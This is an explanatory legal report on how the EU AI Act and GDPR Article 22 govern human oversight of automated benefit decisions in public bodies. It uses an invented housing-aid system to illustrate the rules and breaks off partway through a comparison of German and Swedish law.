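# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems in public bodies under Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act

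## What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk: banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, which are lawful but carry many obligations; limited-risk uses; and uses with little or no risk. Some systems that control access to essential public services are high-risk, so a municipal benefits office can come under the Act.

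The Act divides human oversight, one of its obligations for high-risk systems, between two parties. Article 14 requires whoever builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26(2) requires whoever uses the system to assign that oversight to suitable people. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of either provision but postponed their application to uses such as public benefits until 2 December 2027. Most of the technical standards meant to fill in the detail were still in preparation in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. For now, public bodies therefore have to work mainly from the text of the law.

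### The basic terms

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines the terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority; in public administration, that is the ministry, agency or city running it. Both definitions mention public authorities, so a city that commissions a system and runs it under its own name can be both provider and deployer, and then has the duties of both.

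"Overseer" is a convenient short form for the "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies or authorities) to whom the deployer assigns human oversight under the Act. The Act itself has no single word for them.

Article 14 does not use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which come from outside the Act. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect automatically while a person monitors the system and can intervene. A person in the loop may still approve outputs without properly reviewing them. Wagner et al. (2025) warn against this rubber-stamping and ask what options, data and time the person actually gets.

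The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses one working definition for both arrangements. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight means that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. A human on the loop often reviews an output only after it has taken effect. The applicant may already have the letter, for example, and the overseer then has to undo the decision.

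Automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). With a human on the loop, the bias takes a passive form, because the overseer can rely on the system by doing nothing.

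### An invented example: the housing-aid system

In a hypothetical city, the housing office uses a system that a company developed to decide applications for housing aid. The company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Each working day, the system decides 200 applications and issues the decisions itself, granting 150 and refusing 50. Six of these decisions are wrong. Four refuse aid to households that qualify, and two grant it to households that do not. Caseworkers can override any decision.

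The invented system's error rate is therefore 3% overall, but 8% among refusals and about 1.3% among grants. Nobody in the office knows in advance which six decisions are wrong. A caseworker who approves every decision will reach the correct outcome in 97% of cases without correcting any errors.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to design high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Thorough testing before the sale does not meet this requirement by itself.

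The Act does not define "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word sets the standard for legal assessment, so a provider that takes a measure must also ask whether it worked. The EDPS, which says it is not offering a legal interpretation, calls human involvement "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. On either view, the obvious way to judge oversight in the invented city is by how many of the six wrong decisions the caseworkers find and correct, and how soon.

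Article 14(2) says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a rare error with grave consequences counts. The aim covers both correct use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. If the provider of the invented system designed it for single-household applications, it should expect that a busy office will eventually use it for applications from shared flats too.

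The paragraph emphasises risks that persist despite the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. If better training data would have prevented some of the four wrong refusals, the provider should therefore improve the data rather than count on caseworkers to catch the errors. The EDPS also says that oversight should complement a sound system, and warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect human checks to catch any failures.

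Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". The invented system has a high level of autonomy because its decisions take effect without approval, and it serves people who may lose their homes. If the same software only sorted files for caseworkers to decide, the context would be the same but the autonomy lower, so lighter measures could be enough. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) likewise asks for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where people's rights are at high risk, and says organisations should define and document oversight in every case.

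Article 14(3) then names two types of measure, and a provider may use one or both:

- Measures that the provider builds into the system before sale or first use, when this is technically feasible. In the invented example, a function that reverses a refusal after the letter has gone out would be one.
- Measures that the provider identifies but leaves to the deployer. The provider might specify, for instance, that a caseworker must check every refusal that rests on a missing income document.

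In both cases the provider identifies the measure. The deployer learns which measures it has to implement from the instructions for use, which the provider must supply with the system. A public body would do well to read them before it signs a contract. The text seems to allow a provider to leave every measure to the deployer, but this is hard to imagine in practice for an autonomous system with override, since staff cannot reverse a decision if the software has no means of reversing it.

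The Act's recitals explain its provisions but are not binding by themselves. Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. It also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which an override button alone would not do.

**Paragraph 4: five abilities.** The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do the following.

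- **(a) Understand and monitor.** Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Part of this is about patterns. If the invented system's refusals rose well above the usual 50 a day, no single file would reveal it.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The text applies this "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations. It does not exempt systems that decide by themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the point as a duty to print a warning, and they argue for measures that make the bias less likely. They also note the opposite danger, that overseers learn to distrust the system too much. In the invented city, a caseworker who overturned all 50 refusals would correct four errors and create 46.
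- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** This takes account of the interpretation tools available. If the screen shows "0.9" beside a refusal, the caseworker has to know whether that is the system's confidence in the refusal or the applicant's score on some scale.
- **(d) Decide against the system.** In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These are different powers. Disregarding an output helps when it is advice. Once a refusal has taken effect, the household needs someone to reverse it. The presence of "reverse" in the list also suggests that the legislators expected some outputs to take effect before a person sees them, though whether other law permits this for a given decision is a separate matter.
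- **(e) Intervene or stop.** Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. For the invented system it has to include some answer to what happens to the 200 applications that arrive the next day.

A fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for certain biometric identification systems and does not concern housing aid.

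### What "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" comes directly after "are enabled" in the opening words of Article 14(4). It therefore applies to all five abilities, and it limits how far, and in what form, the provider has to enable each one. The Act gives no separate test for what is appropriate and proportionate, so the natural criteria to use are the three in Article 14(3): risk, autonomy and context.

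The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" does not appear in Article 14(1), so it does not weaken the requirement that oversight be effective. It does not appear in Article 26(2) either. Article 14(4) also begins by stating that its purpose is to implement the first three paragraphs. A provider would defeat that purpose if it relied on proportionality to leave out something that nobody could oversee the system without.

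On this reading, the provider of the invented system could reasonably offer a full explanation for each of the 50 refusals and a shorter one for each of the 150 grants, since a family wrongly refused may lose its home. The expense of building a way to reverse refusals would hardly justify leaving it out. The wording leaves room for disagreement about cases between these two, and a provider that scales down an ability should expect a public customer to ask why.

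### Article 26(2) and (3): the deployer's part

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and "the necessary support".

*Assign* in Article 26(2) means giving the task to particular people, so a general expectation that staff will report anything odd is not enough. Article 26(2) does not set a minimum number of overseers or a share of decisions they must review.

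Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 to determine what the *necessary* qualities are for. On this reading, which makes good sense of the provision, an overseer needs whatever qualities it takes to exercise the five abilities with the particular system in the particular office. They also infer from this link, as a plausible but not settled reading, that deployers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias to the extent that deployers control its causes.

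According to Recital 91, the competence that Article 26(2) requires of overseers includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". Since the Digital Omnibus, Article 4, the Act's general rule on AI literacy, obliges organisations only to support the development of their staff's literacy. The European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Article 26(2) is not limited in this way. A city that runs an AI course for all employees may therefore satisfy Article 4 and still have overseers who lack the competence their task requires.

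Article 26(2) lists *training* separately from competence. A caseworker with twenty years in housing law may be highly competent but never have seen the system's interface, while someone who has just finished the vendor's two-day course may know every screen but be unable to tell whether a refusal is correct.

*Authority* is the power to use the abilities that the provider has built in. A caseworker who needs a manager's signature for each override has limited authority, even if the software lets them override directly. The EDPS adds that people use this power only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system.

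*Support* is the vaguest of the four requirements. It appears in the binding text but not in Recitals 73 and 91, which both mention competence, training and authority. It most naturally covers what overseers cannot bring with them, such as enough time per case, access to the file and someone to ask. These can run out after an overseer is appointed, so the deployer has to keep providing them.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the oversight measures indicated by the provider. The invented city may put its overseers in one central team or spread them over district offices, and it may use existing caseworkers or hire new ones. It may not drop a measure, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system in accordance with the instructions for use. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and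 national law, so the city must still give reasons for a refusal if national law requires them.

### How the two articles interlock

The provider makes oversight possible and the deployer makes it happen. For the invented housing-aid system, the division could look like this:

| Ability | What the provider supplies | What the city adds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Known weaknesses of the system and a daily count of refusals | A caseworker whose job includes looking at the count |
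| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that presents the applicant's documents before the outcome | A workload that leaves time to read them |
| (c) Interpret the output | The reasons for each refusal | Caseworkers who know the housing-aid rules |
| (d) Override or reverse | A function that changes an issued decision | Permission to use it without asking a manager |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A stop function and a defined halt | A person who may trigger it, and staff for the waiting applications |

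If the requirement in either column is not met, the oversight in that row will not work. Suppose the invented city has excellent caseworkers with full authority, but the software only lets them attach a comment to a refusal. They will find wrong refusals but be unable to correct them.

The EDPS describes a real case in which the failure was mostly on the deployer's side. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the classification, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The system's design contributed to the failure because it presented results in a way that made them hard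 to assess, but a clearer presentation would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

Laux and Ruschemeier point to a weakness in this division of labour. Psychological research links automation bias to the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, and to workload, working environment and staff selection, which the deployer controls. Yet the Act mentions the bias only among the provider's obligations. Laux and Ruschemeier narrow this gap by reading the two articles together, but a deployer who reads Article 26(2) alone could overlook the bias.

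A deployer cannot always make up for what the provider has left out. For example, if the system lacks a reversal function, more training for the invented city's caseworkers will not supply one. The city may also have reason to believe that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. In that case, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and to suspend use of the system.

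## Establishing whether the duties apply, to whom and from when

Articles 14 and 26(2) cover only high-risk AI systems, so a public body has to classify its software before it plans any oversight. It should check whether the software is an AI system at all, then whether Annex III lists the use, and then whether the provider can rely on an exception in Article 6(3). If the system is high-risk, the body needs to know whether it is the provider as well as the deployer, and from what date the duties bind it.

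### Is it an AI system?

Public bodies were automating decisions long before machine learning, and much of that software falls outside the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system by several features, of which the decisive one is that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system does not have to keep learning once it is in use, and it needs only some independence from human control. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the ability to infer as indispensable, following Recital 12, which excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

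Suppose the invented city's programmers had written the housing-aid rules directly into code: grant aid if the household's income is below the limit for its size, otherwise refuse. The program would probably not be an AI system, even if it decided 200 applications a day and got some wrong, for example because of a mistyped limit. The city would then have no oversight duties under Articles 14 and 26(2), although data protection law might still restrict the automated decisions. The system in the running example is different because the company trained it on thousands of past housing-aid decisions.

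It is harder to decide whether some rule-based systems count as AI. The Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. A benefits program that chains together several hundred rules of housing law fits that description, even though people wrote every rule. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a category for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" to the codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, so they evidently expect the Act to cover some of these programs.

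Simple statistics are another grey area. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four kinds of system that the Commission places outside the definition:

- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or speed up established methods such as linear or logistic regression
- basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that assesses positions without learning from experience
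- simple predictions, such as estimating a future price from an average.

A public body should be careful with the Commission's mention of regression. Many fraud scores are logistic regressions, and the Commission's examples of AI include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long-established use can indicate that a system only does basic data processing. The objection is a good one because a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers anything.

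When it is unclear whether software counts as AI, it is wiser to treat it as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the definition. A household wrongly refused aid is also harmed just as much when the software is simple.

### Does Annex III list the use?

An AI system can be high-risk by two routes. One runs through product safety law and covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, that need a third-party assessment. The other is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, and it catches most of what public administrations do. Four of the areas deserve particular attention:

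- Essential public benefits and services: evaluating whether a person is eligible, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming the benefit.
- Law enforcement: for example, evaluating the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.
- Migration, asylum and border control: for example, assessing the risk a traveller poses or helping officials examine visa and asylum applications.
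- Critical infrastructure: safety components in the running of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Parliament and Council narrowed the term "safety component" in the Digital Omnibus. A system that only makes a service more efficient does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that reduces a heating network's fuel costs is therefore probably outside Annex III, but not if a fault in it could leave a hospital without heat in winter.

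The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest official guide to the high-risk list so far. Under the draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service if its marketing promotes that use. A public body does not avoid it by outsourcing either, because the entry on benefits also covers private organisations that act on an authority's behalf.

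Housing aid clearly falls under the entry in Annex III, since the Commission names housing benefits and social housing among the essential benefits and services. The entry does not use the word "deny", but the Commission reads it as including refusals. The invented system both evaluates eligibility and grants or refuses the aid, and either function would be enough for the entry to cover it.

The draft also covers systems that do not make decisions themselves. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a caseworker, because the flag can delay an application or lead to its refusal. Another is a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application. Under the draft, a system that only suggests which office should handle an application is not high-risk, and neither is one that assesses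 only claims from companies. If several linked components, including AI agents, together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, so splitting a system into parts does not avoid the high-risk classification.

According to the Commission, a system can be high-risk even if a person always has the final word, though a vendor may tell a public body otherwise. Annex III concerns what a system is for, which adding a person does not change. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it can hardly be a reason for leaving the class. If the invented city made a caseworker approve all 200 decisions each day, it would have a human in the loop instead of on the loop, but the system would still be high-risk.

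A place on the list does not make a use lawful under other legislation.

### Does an exception apply?

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise catch, if the system is intended only for one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type or spotting duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text
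- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need.

Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, but the Commission interprets them all narrowly, in light of whether the system materially influences the decision. A tool that scores applications or labels documents as more or less useful performs more than a narrow procedural task, and a tool that recommends an outcome performs more than a preparatory task.

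Human involvement matters here to a limited extent, because it can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. For example, the Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. This seems optimistic, because a caseworker with a long queue may read only the summary, and a summary that omits a diagnosis can cause a claim to fail as surely as a wrong legal answer from a chatbot. A public body that relies on this exemption should make sure that its staff read the reports themselves.

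**Profiling.** A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if its task is on the list of exceptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The Commission adds that profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, so simply grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling.

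In the invented city, a tool that files new applications under "single person" or "family" could count as a narrow procedural task. If it also estimated how likely each applicant was to fall behind with the rent, it would be profiling applicants and would lose the exception. Profiling staff would have the same effect. The Commission would exempt a quality-control tool that looks for unusual patterns in completed eligibility checks, provided it does not evaluate the officials who did them.

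The housing-aid system fits none of the exceptions because it makes the decisions, so the city does not need to determine whether the system profiles applicants.

A provider that claims an exception must document its assessment that the exception applies before the system goes on the market or into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but simplified it. The Commission encourages public buyers to check the database, and they would be wise to ask for the provider's written assessment too. If the exception holds, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) applies. If it does not, a market surveillance authority can require the provider to make the system comply, and the public body may have been running a high-risk system with no overseers.

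### Is the public body also the provider?

A public body that deploys a system can also become its provider, either by developing the system or by making one of the three changes listed in Article 25(1). The table shows how these rules apply to the invented city.

| What the city does | Who is the provider | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the company's system and follows the instructions | The company | The city only uses the system |
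| Builds the system with its own staff | The city | It develops the system and puts it into service under its own name |
| Buys the system and puts the city's name on it | The city | Own branding; a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| Buys a version that only recommends, and makes it issue decisions by itself | Probably the city | Substantial modification |
| Sets up a general chatbot, sold for office work only, to decide applications | The city | Changed purpose that makes the system high-risk |

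When a city connects a system that only made recommendations directly to its decision letters, it is easy to overlook that this can be a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A provider that expected a caseworker to read every recommendation may have built no way to reverse a decision after the letter has gone out. Nobody has designed oversight for the resulting system, and the city then becomes responsible for meeting Article 14.

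The chatbot case depends on what the vendor has told its customers. In the draft, the European Commission considers a general-purpose system itself high-risk if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The vendor would then be the provider from the start. If the vendor clearly excludes high-risk uses, the responsibility moves to the city.

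When a change under Article 25(1) makes the city the provider, the original provider has to cooperate. As amended in 2026, Article 25(2) requires it to supply the technical documentation needed to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The city with the repurposed chatbot could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

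If the city builds the system in-house, it has both the provider's duties under Article 14 and the deployer's duties under Article 26(2). It has to design the reversal function, the stop function and the caseworkers' screens, write the instructions for use, and then appoint and train the overseers. For benefits systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the city would be assessing its own system. It would be sensible to have caseworkers from outside the development team test the override before launch. If the city builds on a supplier's AI model, Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the city will need.

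A provider that gives its software away still has a provider's duties, because the definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, applies whether or not anyone pays. If the invented city let a neighbouring town use its home-built system for free, the city would be the provider and the town would be a deployer with its own duty to assign overseers.

### From when do the duties apply?

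The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Parliament and Council gave the delay in standards and in setting up national authorities as their reasons for postponing them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as an AI-based medical device in a public hospital.

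Article 111(2) sets a transitional rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the cut-off date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

The cut-off date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It used to be 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still give that date. The adopted text refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter on high-risk systems, and the copy of the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has the same wording. One section of Chapter III,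 on the bodies that certify AI systems, has applied since August 2025. But Recital 39 of the Omnibus describes the grace period as covering systems that were in place before "the relevant provisions" apply, which supports the later dates.

If the invented city puts a home-built system into service in March 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. If it launches the same system in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day. If it launches in March 2027 but significantly redesigns the system in 2029, the redesign ends the grace period.

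For purchased systems, the grace period depends on when the first unit of the same type and model reached the EU market, according to Recital 39. The city could therefore buy a system in 2028 and still benefit from the grace period if the company had sold an identical one to another city in 2026. Relying on this would still be short-sighted, because a five-year contract signed in December 2026 runs past August 2030, and a reversal function will probably cost more to add later than to specify now.

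### Where the guidance stands

The European Commission published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's article, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding either, but a public body that departs from them should record its reasons.

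Guidance on oversight itself is further behind. The Digital Omnibus instructs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight duties, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. It sets no deadline, although Recital 40 calls for supporting measures "in due time". The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help with borderline cases such as the system that previously only made recommendations.

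Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight, because the Act presumes that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the only standard published by late October 2026 concerns quality management for providers. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public enquiry from August to October 2026, a stage at which comments can still change the text. It will create a presumption of conformity only after the final version is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

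ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight, may offer useful practical advice but does not create the presumption of conformity. Even with a finished European standard, the invented city would still have to show for itself that it has met Article 26(2), because the presumption covers requirements for the system, such as those in Article 14.

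## Checking whether the system may decide before a person does

The AI Act regulates how providers build high-risk systems and how deployers oversee them, but it does not give a public body permission to let a system decide. Recital 63 confirms this, and Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law in place. The invented city could therefore meet every requirement of Articles 14 and 26(2) and still issue 200 unlawful decisions a day.

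Whether the city needs permission depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. The permission usually has to come from national law. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the city needs any required permission from the first day the system decides, regardless of the AI Act's later dates and grace period.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits

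Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The invented system's decisions clearly qualify, because each one settles a household's claim to aid and no person takes part before the letter goes out. The 150 daily grants count as well as the 50 refusals, because the wording covers legal effects of any kind. Article 22 is not limited to AI, so it would still cover the hand-coded housing-aid program that probably falls outside the AI Act.

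In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it. The city therefore has to comply without waiting for a household to complain, even though the phrase "right not to be subject" could be read as requiring people to object first.

Article 22(2) allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A city that decides on a statutory benefit is not concluding a contract. Consent is a weak basis too, because it has to be free, and a household that needs help with the rent can hardly refuse. That leaves authorisation by law. (Police and criminal justice authorities come under a separate directive, which has a similar rule.)

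An authorising law must also lay down suitable measures to protect the people concerned. Article 22(3) lists some minimum rights, but only for the contract and consent exceptions. The CJEU nevertheless requires them where a law authorises the decision, and adds further safeguards from Recital 71 of the GDPR. The law must provide at least for:

- appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures
- technical and organisational measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors
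- data security, and measures against discriminatory effects
- the person's right to obtain human intervention, to put their point of view and to challenge the decision.

As Article 22(2) is worded, these safeguards belong in the law itself. If a statute only allows "automated processing of applications", the city probably cannot supply the missing safeguards by promising human intervention in an office manual.

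A housing office can easily miss two further limits. Article 22(4) bars automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An application that mentions a wheelchair user's need for a ground-floor flat contains health data. Recital 71 recommends that automated decisions not concern a child. The recital is not binding, and the applicant is normally an adult. But many households that apply for housing aid include children, so the city should at least ask whether the legislature considered them.

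### Why a later override does not make the decision human

The structure of Article 22 suggests that a caseworker's power to override the invented system's decisions does not stop them being "solely" automated. Human intervention is one of the safeguards that an automated decision needs in order to be lawful. If the mere possibility of intervention stopped a decision being solely automated, any body that provided the safeguard would escape the rule that requires it.

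Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base the difference on the human's causal role. They call a human in the loop a "gate", because there is no decision without them, and a human on the loop a "switch", because the decision goes ahead by default. They count even a short veto window before execution as a switch. By their test, the city would not change the default by holding its letters overnight and sending every one that no caseworker had stopped.

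Even if the invented city's caseworkers had corrected all six wrong decisions, a person would have determined the outcome in only those six cases, and the other 194 would still have been automated. In the six, the household would have received an automated decision first, and four of those decisions were refusals that may have led a family to give up a flat.

Baum and Laux also point out that lawyers often equate human oversight with having a person take part in the decision. Many read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring such a person, but Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act concerns someone who stands outside the process and can correct it. Good oversight under Article 14 therefore does not take a decision outside the scope of Article 22.

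Under the AI Act, the overseer decides when to intervene, but the household can demand intervention under the GDPR. So a city whose caseworkers check a sample of refusals still needs a way for any of the 50 refused households to reach a person who can reconsider the case.

### What SCHUFA means for an official who follows a score

If being able to override a decision later is not enough, a public body can instead have the system recommend and an official decide. The SCHUFA judgment limits how far the body can rely on this arrangement.

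SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates scores predicting, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

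The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would then not have to explain its scoring, and the bank would not have the information to explain it.

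According to an essay in Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, much depends on that factual finding. A score that a lender treats as one consideration among several might not be a decision. The Court did not set a percentage at which influence becomes too strong.

An official's signature does not prove that a person made the decision. Suppose the invented city made one caseworker approve all 200 decisions in a seven-hour day, which would leave about two minutes for each. The approval would be a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since nothing would go out without it, but the system would in substance be deciding. A court that follows SCHUFA would probably find that the system made the decisions, despite the signature.

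However, a high rate of agreement does not by itself show whether a person or the system decides. Of the invented system's 50 daily refusals, 46 are correct, so a perfectly careful caseworker would confirm 92% of them. An inattentive one would confirm 100%, a difference of only four cases a day. The city would need better evidence, such as whether caseworkers open the applicant's documents, have time to read them and can go against the recommendation without asking anyone.

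It is less clear how the judgment applies when one authority both calculates the score and takes the decision. Part of the Court's reasoning concerned the split between SCHUFA, which calculated the score, and the bank, which used it. A city that runs its own system does both. The question is then whether the official's decision is itself based solely on automated processing, and the city would struggle to argue that it is not if the official adds nothing to the score.

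### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal is in the data bill of the Digital Omnibus package, which is separate from the AI bill that became law in July 2026. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also have made the contract exception available even where a person could make the decision.

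EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. This concern is reasonable for lenders and employers, but the change would have mattered less to a benefits office, because a public body would still have needed a law that authorised the decision and contained safeguards.

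In the Council, the member states' governments moved away from the Commission's version. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise keeps the Commission's idea only in a recital, which clarifies that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if it is not the only way to take the decision. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no later change to this part.

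The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two cannot start until then. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 therefore still applies, and a city that plans to launch a system in 2027 should work from it.

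### Three national answers

Because Article 22 leaves authorisation largely to national law, the same housing-aid system could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. Much depends on whether the law gives officials discretion, meaning a choice between outcomes. An office has no discretion under a rule that grants aid to every household below an income limit, but it does have discretion under a rule that it "may" grant aid in cases of hardship.

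Germany has the strictest general rule of the three countries compared here. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge an open legal concept, such as a candidate's suitability, which courts review only to a limited extent. An authority therefore cannot fully automate hardship decisions under this section, whatever safeguards it has.

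Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, not section 35a, governs German social benefits, including housing benefit (*Wohngeld*). Section 31a itself permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant has stated but the automated procedure would not pick up. The section does not mention discretion, though a hardship request would normally be a reason to involve an official.

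Sweden is the most permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 lists automated decisions as one way for an authority to decide, alongside decisions by one official or several together. Rules on delegation limited municipalities' use of automated decisions until an amendment to the Local Government Act in July 2022. Section 28 makes no exception for discretionary decisions, but authorities must still investigate each case adequately and give reasons, which they will find hard to do with a system that cannot weigh individual circumstances.

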